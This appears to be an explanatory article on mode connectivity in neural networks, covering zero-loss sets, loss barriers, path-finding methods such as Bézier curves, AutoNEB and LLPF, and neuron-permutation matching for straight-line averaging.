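# Mode connectivity and disconnected solution sets in neural networks, and when optimizers end in separate basins

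## What it means for two trained networks to be connected

Mode connectivity is the existence of a continuous path of low loss between two trained neural networks. Each "mode" is a setting of the weights at which training stopped with a small error. Two networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same task usually end far apart. Crisostomi (2026) recounts in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining trained networks, that in 2018 two groups independently found curved paths between such networks along which the error barely rose. Researchers had long assumed that each network lay at the bottom of its own isolated valley. The straight line between the same two networks usually crosses a region of high error, so whether they count as connected depends on which paths one allows and how much error one tolerates along them.

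### Networks as points

Much of the theory concerns a small kind of network, the two-layer ReLU network. An input x, which is a list of numbers, goes to a hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron i multiplies the entries of x by its own input weights wᵢ, adds up the products, and applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones by zero. The output is the sum of the results, each multiplied by an output weight aᵢ:

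f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x)

The number m is the width. If we write all the weights in a single list, each setting of the weights is a point in the parameter space, which has one dimension per weight.

The loss L measures how far the network's outputs at a given point are from the targets in the training data. A common choice is the squared error, the sum of (f(x) − y)² over all training examples, where y is the target. Training begins at a random point and takes many small steps that on the whole lower the loss. The zero-loss set is the set of points where the loss is zero, so that the network fits every training example.

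A network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable weights than there are constraints from the training data. Many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly. Suppose the network has N weights and the data consist of n examples with one target number each. Every example imposes one equation, f(x) = y, and each equation normally removes one dimension, so the set of exact fits should have dimension N − n. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) turns this heuristic into a theorem. The proof combines the n errors into one smooth map from parameter space to n-dimensional space. The zero-loss set is the set of points this map sends to zero. By Sard's theorem, almost every value of such a map is "regular", and the points sent to a regular value form a smooth surface of dimension N − n. If zero is not regular, an arbitrarily small change to the targets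 makes it regular. For networks with b output numbers, the dimension is N − bn.

The theorem requires the output to vary smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero. It also requires distinct inputs and N greater than n, and the result may hold only after that tiny change to the data. The zero-loss set could still be empty under these conditions, but Cooper rules this out for feedforward networks with a smoothed ReLU whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cites the result as a way to extend its own bounds to networks with smooth activations.

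The dimension of a surface doesn't determine how many separate pieces it has, though. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020), describes the same surface as "possibly disconnected", and most of the difficulty is in determining whether it is.

### Paths, components and barriers

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, give the usual definition of a path. Two points of a set S are connected in S if some continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 starts at one point, ends at the other and takes all its values in S. In other words, one can move from the first point to the second without jumping and without leaving S. A component of S is a largest part of S within which every two points are connected in this way. (Topologists also use a slightly weaker notion of connectedness.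 Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, point out that the sets on which the two notions differ are mostly artificial and unlikely to turn up in deep learning.)

Whether two networks are connected depends on the choice of S. Any two are connected if S is the whole parameter space, and the strictest choice is the zero-loss set. Between these are the sublevel sets, each of which contains all parameter settings whose loss is at most a given number c. Work on real networks needs sublevel sets because cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, never reaches exactly zero. Raising c can connect points that were in different components, but it never disconnects points that were already connected.

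A loss barrier measures how badly a particular path fails. Let the path γ run from network A at t = 0 to network B at t = 1. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, define its barrier as the largest value, over all t, of

L(γ(t)) − [(1 − t)·L(A) + t·L(B)]

The term in brackets is the straight-line interpolation between the two end losses. Because it is subtracted, a path has no barrier if its loss only rises steadily from a good network to a worse one. Crisostomi instead subtracts the average of the two end losses, which gives nearly the same result when those losses are similar.

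Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier along the straight line between them is negligible. Here, a basin is a region in which straight lines of low loss join the trained networks. One component may contain many basins. Elsewhere, "basin" often means all the starting points from which descent leads to the same minimum.

### The smallest example

A network with one input, one hidden unit and no ReLU has output a·w·x. On the single training example x = 1, y = 1, its loss is (aw − 1)², so the zero-loss set is the curve aw = 1. This curve is one-dimensional, which fits Cooper's count of two weights minus one constraint. It is a hyperbola with two branches, one where a and w are both positive and one where both are negative, and these branches are separate components of the zero-loss set. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a = 0, where the output is zero and the loss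 is 1.

Now add a second hidden unit. The condition becomes a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1, which describes a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, and this surface is in one piece. To see why, write uᵢ = (aᵢ + wᵢ)/2 and vᵢ = (aᵢ − wᵢ)/2, so that aᵢwᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The condition then reads

u₁² + u₂² = 1 + v₁² + v₂²

For each choice of v₁ and v₂, the possible (u₁, u₂) form a circle whose radius is at least 1 and changes continuously with v₁ and v₂. Since each circle is connected and (v₁, v₂) ranges over a whole plane, the surface is connected. With a single unit, the equation is u² = 1 + v², and each v gives only two points, one on each branch.

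One explicit path is a₁ = w₁ = cos t and a₂ = w₂ = sin t, with t running from 0 to π. The output for x = 1 is cos²t + sin²t = 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero while the first unit goes from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). When the first unit passes through zero, the second supplies the output.

The spare unit joins the two branches, and a larger network without one could still have a disconnected solution set. Zhao and colleagues study linear networks with l layers, square weight matrices and full-rank data, where a perfect fit requires every matrix to be invertible. The zero-loss set of such a network has 2^(l−1) components at any width, because the determinant of an invertible matrix cannot change sign without passing through zero. The curve aw = 1 is the case of two layers and width one.

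### Three kinds of separation

People who write that two networks are "not connected" may mean any of three things, here in order of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that the loss rises on the straight line between the two networks. In the two-unit network, with the weights in the order a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂, the straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) passes through the origin, where the loss is 1, although the circular route above joins the same points at zero loss. The height of a straight-line barrier is also a poor guide to whether another path exists. On the hyperbola, (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) lie on the same branch, yet at their midpoint the product aw is about 4.5 and the loss is about 12.4. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches, but the loss on the line between them never rises above 1. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for networks with a suitable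 scaling property in their last two layers, showing that some pairs of perfect solutions in the same component have a straight-line barrier as high as one likes. But the construction needs very large weights, and for solutions related by this scaling, the barrier stays bounded if the weights do.

A stronger claim is that training that has settled near one network does not move to the other. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found this in image classifiers. Low-loss paths connected their trained networks, but when they restarted noisy training partway along a path and confined it to that path, it drifted back to one end. This claim concerns the training procedure as much as the landscape, so a different step size or noise level could change the result.

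The strongest claim is that the two networks lie in different components of the zero-loss set, so no zero-loss path connects them. The two branches of aw = 1 are disconnected in this way. Zhang and colleagues construct a small ReLU network and a data set for which the solutions associated with two different optimizers are also in separate components.

A stronger claim in this ordering does not always imply the weaker ones. If two perfect solutions lie in different components, the loss must rise along every path between them, including the straight line. But an optimizer can be confined without a loss barrier. Among networks that shared the early part of their training, Di Carlo and colleagues found that the force pushing training back persisted after the loss barrier had disappeared. An optimizer also takes steps of finite size, so in principle it can jump between components that no continuous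 zero-loss path connects. A straight-line barrier is by far the easiest of the three to measure, but on its own it supports only the weakest claim.

### Two symmetries

Some of the distance between trained networks does not reflect any difference in what they compute. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, and moving each neuron's input and output weights with it, does not change the network's function, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of m neurons has m! orderings (3,628,800 for ten neurons), and Crisostomi notes that the number for a deeper network is the product of the factorials of all its hidden widths.

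This happens even in the two-unit example. The settings (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are the same network with its units swapped. Halfway along the straight line between them, all four weights equal ½, so the output is ½ instead of 1 and the loss is ¼. A network can therefore be separated from a reordered copy of itself by a barrier on the straight line between them. A quarter turn along the circular route also connects the two settings, and the loss stays at zero throughout.

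ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so one can multiply a neuron's input weights by c, divide its output weight by c, and leave the function unchanged. Because c can vary continuously, the equivalent settings form a continuous curve that extends to infinity. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that continuous symmetries extend a single minimum into a connected set, while discrete ones such as permutation only produce copies of it elsewhere in parameter space. Whether those copies lie in one connected component depends on what else the zero-loss set contains. It usually contains many other settings, since two settings can agree on every training input and still compute different functions elsewhere.

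### Three optimizers

An optimizer is a rule for updating a network's weights using the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance downhill. Each batch gives a slightly different estimate, so the steps are noisy.

AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square for each weight. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with steep and shallow slopes move by comparable amounts. Separately, it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which is called weight decay.

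Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. According to PyTorch's *Muon* documentation, it accumulates past gradients into a momentum matrix, then applies a few rounds of a procedure called Newton–Schulz, which brings the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in its principal directions) close to one another. It then steps along the result, again with weight decay. Muon handles only the weight matrices of hidden layers. A standard method such as AdamW updates the biases and embeddings, so a "Muon-trained" network is partly trained with AdamW.

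### Why the question matters

Whether a straight path connects two trained networks matters in practice because many methods combine networks by averaging their weights. The average of two networks is the midpoint of the straight line between them. If that line crosses a high barrier, the average performs badly, even when both originals are good and a curved path joins them. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise checking whether an algorithm's solutions are approximately connected before averaging them.

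The other reason is that training recipes change. AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models trained with Muon; the article *Gram Newton-Schulz* adds GLM-5. Much of what researchers know about trained networks comes from SGD and AdamW, and if Muon leads to a different part of the solution set, they may need to recheck some of it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares how much language models of 30 to 600 million parameters learn and forget in later fine-tuning, and finds that the gap between the two optimizers changes sign with the amount of pretraining data. This difference in behaviour does not by itself show that the networks are in separate basins, let alone separate components.

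## Finding a curved low-loss path between two networks

In the two-unit example, a circle whose equation we can write down joins the two perfect solutions. Nobody can write such an equation for a network with millions of weights, so researchers search for paths numerically. In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, Freeman and Bruna (2016) took the midpoint of the straight line between two networks and trained it until its loss fell below a threshold. They then checked the segments joining it to each network, and repeated this wherever the loss was still too high. The method connected small networks, but those trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, were only about 80% accurate. Two methods published in 2018 found paths between much more accurate networks.

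### Training the bend of a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, hold the two trained networks A and B fixed and train the shape of the path between them. The simplest path has one adjustable point θ, which is itself a full setting of the weights. In a polygonal chain, θ is the corner where two straight segments meet:

φ(t) = (1 − 2t)·A + 2t·θ, for t from 0 to ½

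φ(t) = (2 − 2t)·θ + (2t − 1)·B, for t from ½ to 1

A quadratic Bézier curve sets out from A towards θ and bends smoothly round to B, usually without touching θ:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·A + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·B

The quantity to minimise is the expected loss at a random position on the path:

ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt

Each step draws a random t between 0 and 1, builds the network φ(t), and computes the gradient of its loss on a batch of training examples. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is that gradient times the coefficient of θ in the formula for φ(t), which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bézier curve. The point θ then moves a small distance against this gradient. One pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

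A single bend removes most of the loss barrier between two solutions of the two-unit network. Let A = (1, 1, 0, 0) and B = (−1, −1, 0, 0), and put the bend at θ = (0, 0, b, b). On the Bézier curve, both weights of the first unit equal 1 − 2t, and both weights of the second equal 2t(1 − t)b. The average loss along the curve is lowest at b ≈ 2.12, where the average is about 0.02 and the maximum is about 0.05. On the straight line, the average is 0.53 and the maximum is 1. No choice of θ makes the loss zero along the whole curve, because a curve with one bend cannot follow the circle.

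Garipov and colleagues tried this on several image classifiers, training the two networks in each pair from different random weights. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, while the ResNets add shortcuts that skip layers. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Each entry below gives the highest training loss, including a small penalty on large weights, followed by the highest test error in per cent.

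| Network and data | Trained networks | Straight line | Bézier curve | One-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 / 7.0 | 2.57 / 90.0 | 0.04 / 7.0 | 0.045 / 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 / 5.7 | 2.61 / 80.0 | 0.022 / 6.2 | 0.047 / 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 / 4.6 | 2.20 / 66.6 | 0.038 / 4.8 | 0.037 / 10.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 / 29.9 | 4.94 / 99.0 | 0.141 / 31.2 | 0.2 / 30.9 |
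| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 / 24.4 | 5.53 / 98.8 | 0.098 / 26.1 | 0.109 / 26.1 |

Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%, so the worst network on the straight line between the two VGG-16s is no better than a guess. Error and loss along the curves stay close to those of the trained networks, except on the chain for the Wide ResNet, where the test error more than doubles although the training loss barely changes. The same method also worked on a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its test perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, lower being better) peaked at 616 on the straight line and at 84 on the Bézier curve, compared with 79 for the trained networks.

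More than one low-loss path can connect the same two networks. Two polygonal chains between the same pair of VGG-16s ended with their corners 29.6 apart in weight space, while the networks themselves were 50 apart.

Constant accuracy alone would have been weak evidence. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales each layer's outputs), one can shrink all the weights of A towards zero, scaling the biases to match, without changing the predicted labels until the origin. One can then grow the weights of B from zero the same way. This path exists for any two such networks and preserves accuracy everywhere except at the origin, but the loss rises substantially along it. Garipov and colleagues therefore also checked the loss, and found that networks along their curves make usefully different predictions. An ensemble of one endpoint and a network at least 40% of the way along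 the curve did as well as an ensemble of both endpoints.

*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) uses curved low-loss paths to connect randomly initialised networks that solve physical equations, and concludes that the networks lie in "the same basin". This is a looser use of "basin" than the one that requires the loss to stay low along the straight line between two networks.

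The quadratic curve is limited to a single plane, according to the web page *Visualizing Mode Connectivity*. Its one adjustable point also cannot shape the early and late parts of the path independently, so *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) uses a cubic curve with two adjustable points.

### Relaxing a chain of pivots

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) tried to lower the highest loss on the path instead of the average. They adapted the Automated Nudged Elastic Band (AutoNEB), a method from molecular physics.

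The method begins with a few settings of the weights, called pivots, spaced equally along the straight line between the two networks. Simulated springs connect neighbouring pivots, and each pivot moves towards lower loss. If the springs are weak, the pivots slide away from the stretch with the highest loss, where they are most needed. If the springs are stiff, they pull the chain straight, so it cuts across bends in the low-loss path. The "nudged" version avoids both problems by letting the loss push pivots only at right angles to the chain and the springs pull them only along it. In practice, Draxler and colleagues dropped the springs and spaced the pivots out again at every iteration.

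After each round, they measured the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots. They inserted a new pivot wherever the loss exceeded a linear interpolation between the losses at those two pivots by at least 20% of the range of losses along the path. They ran 14 rounds, with smaller steps in the later ones.

A chain can still settle into a poor route. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture, so they could replace a bad direct path between two networks with a detour through others. A path from network A to B and a path from B to C together join A to C, and the highest loss on the combined path is the larger of the two paths' maximum losses.

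On CIFAR-10, the trained ResNet-20s had an average training loss of 0.016, and the loss along the paths between them peaked at 0.032 on average. For the largest DenseNet, an architecture in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, the loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026. By comparison, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3. Barriers were higher on CIFAR-100, where the loss for ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.30. An untrained network has a loss of 4.6 on that dataset. Across the deep architectures, test error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

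Draxler and colleagues call these paths "essentially flat" and conjecture that the low-loss region is a single connected component. "Essentially flat" is a fair description relative to an untrained network's loss, but on some paths the loss peaked at six to eight times its value at the endpoints.

### Moving one layer at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues argue in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) that neither method reliably connects independent runs. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released sets the same random seed by default, so running it twice starts both networks from identical weights. When Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way, the cosine similarity between corresponding layers ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. With different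 seeds, the similarity was close to zero, and the curve found between two such networks had a peak training loss above 1.15.

Garipov and colleagues state that they used different initialisations, and they ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the criticised script uses PyTorch. The script's default seed therefore does not show that their 2018 results came from related networks. The failed search is more troubling, though it concerns one pair of networks. It is also consistent with *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (Tatro, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which found that a good planar curve is easier to learn if the neurons of the two networks are matched first.

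Tian and colleagues also ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 with its original settings. The peak losses ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, far above the 0.032 reported in 2018. Some of the gap may arise because the 2018 figure is an average over the best available routes, including detours, while the new figures describe single runs. A single run of AutoNEB is evidently unreliable, as Draxler and colleagues had warned.

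The alternative that Tian and colleagues propose, Low-Loss Path Finding (LLPF), walks from A to B in thousands of small steps. Each step has four parts:

1. Move the weights of selected layers slightly towards B.
2. Rescale each layer so that its weights have the same variance as at the start, because averaging unrelated networks shrinks the weights and hinders further training.
3. Train briefly, usually until the loss falls below a threshold.
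4. Rescale again, and record the result as the next point on the path.

The choice of which layers to move matters most. The walk begins by moving a few layers and adds others in stages, typically in the order data flow through the network. When Tian and colleagues moved all layers of a ResNet-18 at once, the walk ran into a barrier and stopped. Without the rescaling, the loss rose to about 0.2 instead of 0.04.

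They repeated the search at least ten times for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10, including a small transformer, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path. With more tuning and computation, they found a ResNet-18 path that stayed below 0.006. They also used a companion procedure that moves a network towards the origin to connect networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay. The comparison with AutoNEB is slightly imperfect because ResNet-18 is much wider than ResNet-20, and Draxler and colleagues found lower barriers in wider networks. LLPF also took 21 hours on an H100 processor, about three times as long as AutoNEB. Test loss rose along the ResNet-18 paths even though training loss stayed low.

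In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the method to two models that do not classify images. One is a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and the other is NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. For each model, they trained two networks from different seeds and adapted the order in which the method moves the layers. They moved corresponding layers of the diffusion model's two halves together, from the outside in, and alternated between the image and text parts of NanoCLIP.

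On the new paths, training loss peaked at about 0.03 for the diffusion model and 0.09 for NanoCLIP, compared with 0.17 and 6.69 on the AutoNEB paths. NanoCLIP's training accuracy stayed at or above 95% on the new path but fell to 5% on the AutoNEB path. When Yao and colleagues replaced Adam with SGD within the search, NanoCLIP's loss rose by as much as a hundredfold. These results show that such paths exist, but with only one pair of networks per model, they give little evidence of how often the search succeeds.

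Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images at each of 41 points along the diffusion path. Images from the middle generally scored worse than those from the ends on a standard measure of image quality, although the training loss was almost the same.

Researchers have since applied LLPF to other tasks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), for example, uses it to connect independently trained networks that add numbers modulo 97, with a loss threshold of 0.001 on the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues examine whether low-loss paths also connect networks trained with AdamW to networks trained with Muon.

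### What a search can establish

All these methods measure the loss at finitely many points. Garipov and colleagues used 121 per curve, and Tian and colleagues checked 50 between consecutive points of their walk. The loss is continuous, but Draxler and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how steeply it can rise, so it could spike between two samples. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) found this in a network with only 136 weights, where the pivots of a path had low loss but the points interpolated between them had much higher loss. Dense sampling makes such a spike unlikely. For NanoCLIP, Yao and colleagues tested 20 extra points between each consecutive pair, and the highest loss increased by less than 5.3%.

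A walk may also stop short of its target. The last recorded point on the diffusion path was close to B but not equal to it. Loss on the straight line from that point to B peaked at 0.038, slightly higher than on the rest of the path, so the complete path to B has a maximum loss of 0.038.

A finely sampled path is therefore strong evidence that two networks lie in the same component of the sublevel set at the highest loss measured on the path, but it is not evidence about the zero-loss set. For example, if we change the target of the earlier one-unit network from 1 to 0.1, the perfect solutions satisfy aw = 0.1 and still form two separate branches. The straight line through the origin joins these branches with a peak loss of 0.01, so a search with a threshold of 0.04 would find a connection. A low loss along the path also doesn't mean that training would follow it, since the surface may curve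 more sharply in the middle than at the ends.

A failed search is harder to interpret, because the search is itself a non-convex optimisation problem and can get stuck. In the two-unit network, suppose we start the bend θ at the midpoint of the straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0), which is the origin. The second unit then has zero weights everywhere on the path. The gradient for each of its two weights is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero at every t and the weights stay at zero. The first unit alone cannot cross between the branches at low loss, so the search ends with a peak loss of at least 1. If θ instead starts with small positive values for both of the second unit's weights, gradient descent finds the good bend at b ≈ 2.12.

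From nearly 40 small transformers, Tian and colleagues picked a pair that AutoNEB had failed to connect. LLPF then connected them along a path whose training loss peaked below 0.3, which is not especially low but is far lower than the peak on AutoNEB's path. Freeman and Bruna had already cautioned that their algorithm can show that two networks are connected, but not that they are disconnected.

Proving that two networks are disconnected at low loss requires showing that every path between them passes through a point of high loss. Freeman and Bruna give an example with two hidden ReLU units and inputs drawn from two clusters in the plane. Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped. The input weights form a two-by-two matrix, and swapping its rows reverses the sign of its determinant, so every path from A to B must contain a point where the determinant is zero, as with the linear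 networks of Zhao and colleagues. At that point, the input weights of the two units lie along a single line and the average squared error is at least ½, while A and B can have errors arbitrarily close to zero.

The barrier also depends on the network having no spare units. Draxler and colleagues describe a similar swap in a network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With only two hidden neurons, the network must misclassify at least one input during the swap. With a third, the spare neuron can take over the first neuron's role while the first changes to take the second's. The second can then take the first's original role, and the network classifies every input correctly throughout.

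## Straight paths after matching neurons

A straight line changes all the weights at once, so it cannot exchange two neurons in stages. In the earlier two-unit network, this halved the output midway between the two orders, and with ReLU it can reduce the output to zero. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU neurons, with input weights 1 and −1 and both output weights equal to 1. Its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Swapping the neurons gives input weights −1 and 1 and the same function. A fraction t of the way along the straight line between these settings, the input weights are 1 − 2t and −(1 − 2t), so the output is |1 − 2t|·|x|. At the midpoint, both input weights are zero, and the network outputs zero for every x.

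If we swap the second network's neurons back before drawing the line, the two networks have identical parameters and the barrier disappears. Separately trained networks don't compute exactly the same function, so no reordering can make their parameters identical, but the right reordering might still remove most of the barrier.

*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a conjecture that *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) restates as follows: if two networks A and B are wide enough, then with high probability some permutation π of B's neurons makes the barrier on the straight line from A to π(B) very small. On this view, independent runs of SGD reach the same basin and look far apart only because the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

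### Matching as an assignment problem

Trying every order is hopeless, since a single layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ of them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed a shortcut called weight matching, which pairs up neurons that have similar weights. In a two-layer network, the similarity of neuron i in A and neuron j in B is

Sᵢⱼ = wᵢᴬ·wⱼᴮ + aᵢᴬ·aⱼᴮ

Matching pairs each neuron of A with a different neuron of B to maximize their total similarity. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in time that grows as m³ for m neurons. Reordering B's weights does not change the sum of their squares, so the pairing with the highest total similarity also brings B as close as possible to A. In the |x| example, A's first neuron has similarity 0 with B's first neuron and 2 with B's second, so the best pairing swaps B's two neurons.

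Deeper networks are harder to match because each layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so the best order for one layer depends on the order chosen for its neighbours. The joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Weight matching, which needs no data, reorders one layer at a time while keeping the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. *Git Re-Basin* also describes two methods that use data. One pairs neurons that respond alike, and the other adjusts the permutation to lower the loss of the interpolated network.

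Ainsworth and colleagues found no linear connectivity between normal-width networks trained on CIFAR-10 after matching their neurons, but the barrier fell to zero as they widened the networks. According to Ito and colleagues, this required a VGG-16 about 4 times its normal width and a ResNet-20 about 32 times its normal width. Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that matching may fail in thin networks because the search misses good permutations or because some symmetry other than permutation matters.

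In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu study two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They show that as the width grows, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

### Repairing the averaged network

Even well-matched neurons respond somewhat differently, and averaging them weakens their signals. Suppose the inputs to two matched first-layer ReLUs each have variance s² across the training examples, and their correlation is ρ. The corresponding ReLU in the averaged network receives the average of these inputs, which has variance s²(1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls by 30%. Later layers weaken the signal further, so a deep averaged network can end up with activations that barely vary from one input to another.

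This helps explain why normalisation matters. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues point out in *BUMP* (2026) that the zero barriers in *Git Re-Basin* came only from networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations for every input, which undoes much of the shrinkage. Batch normalisation instead uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit once the weights have changed. In 2022, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues proposed a correction called REPAIR. It measures each neuron's response to data in the interpolated network, then rescales the neuron so that its mean and variance match those of the original networks. This extended the matching results to networks with batch normalisation and to networks without normalisation. Because REPAIR modifies the network at each point on the line, a low barrier after the correction is weaker evidence about the original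 loss surface than a low barrier without it.

The line between two matched networks is also not always flat. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, matched them in pairs, and looked for the best network on each line instead of the worst. At 16 times normal width, moving 10% of the way towards the matched partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same move towards an unmatched partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving towards a random point at the same distance made almost no difference. Accuracy peaked near the ends of the matched lines and dropped towards the midpoint. The gains are tiny, but they show that a matched partner lies in a better direction than an unmatched one, even for networks that have finished training. At normal and double width, the barriers stayed large after matching and the peaks were negligible.

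### Wide networks that need no matching

Ito and colleagues tested the assumption that wide networks are easier to match because they have more permutations to choose from. They widened networks and averaged them without any matching. On CIFAR-10, averaging two VGG-11 networks at 16 times normal width lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging two ResNet-20s at 32 times normal width lowered it by 2.7 points. When the networks were weight-matched first, averaging lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 5.1 points, although the results varied a lot between pairs. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging did little harm.

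A four-neuron version of the |x| network shows how this can happen. A uses the first two neurons and B uses the last two, with all unused weights at zero. At the midpoint, every input and output weight in use is half its original size, so each pair of neurons contributes ¼|x| and the output is ½|x|. The two networks don't interfere with each other in the averaged one, and only the scale of the output is wrong.

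Ito and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in wide trained networks. Most neurons in a layer were nearly inactive, the active neurons of A and B seldom coincided, and the weights of each network almost ignored the signals of the other. In a network with L layers, the output at a fraction λ of the way from B to A is then close to

λᴸ·f_A(x) + (1 − λ)ᴸ·f_B(x)

where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the two networks. At the midpoint this is a scaled-down average of the two sets of outputs, so the merged network predicts much the same labels as an ensemble of the originals. Cross-entropy does depend on scale, and the raw test loss at the midpoint stayed above that of the original networks. The barrier came close to zero only after Ito and colleagues multiplied the outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, a step called temperature calibration. It also depended on strong weight decay,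 which leaves networks using only a few directions in each layer. When they reduced the weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned for the VGG-11s and ResNet-20s.

Matching can produce the same arrangement in narrower networks. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for the neuron order that minimizes interference between the two networks, whereas weight matching searches for the order that makes them most alike. They approximately solve the resulting quadratic assignment problem. The table shows the test accuracy in per cent at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs of networks.

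| Network and data | Original networks | No matching | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 is striking because the network has its normal width. The calibrated loss at the midpoint was also no higher than the original networks' loss.

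But two networks can have low interference even if they have learned different things. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai also merged a ResNet-20 trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes with one trained on the other five, adding the weights instead of averaging them so that the signals would not shrink. The merged network was 83.3% accurate on the combined test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two. A low barrier reached in this way is therefore poor evidence for the conjecture's underlying idea that independent runs find the same solution with the neurons in a different order.

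### Symmetries of transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have other symmetries besides permutations. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back. The update comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and from a feed-forward part with ordinary hidden neurons.

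Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, match the attention heads and feed-forward neurons of transformers. A head's query and key matrices affect its output only through their product, and so do its value and output matrices. One can therefore multiply one matrix of a pair by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other. Theus and colleagues describe each head by its two products, a canonical form that removes this arbitrary choice. The heads in a layer can also appear in any order, because the layer adds up their outputs, and so can the feed-forward neurons.

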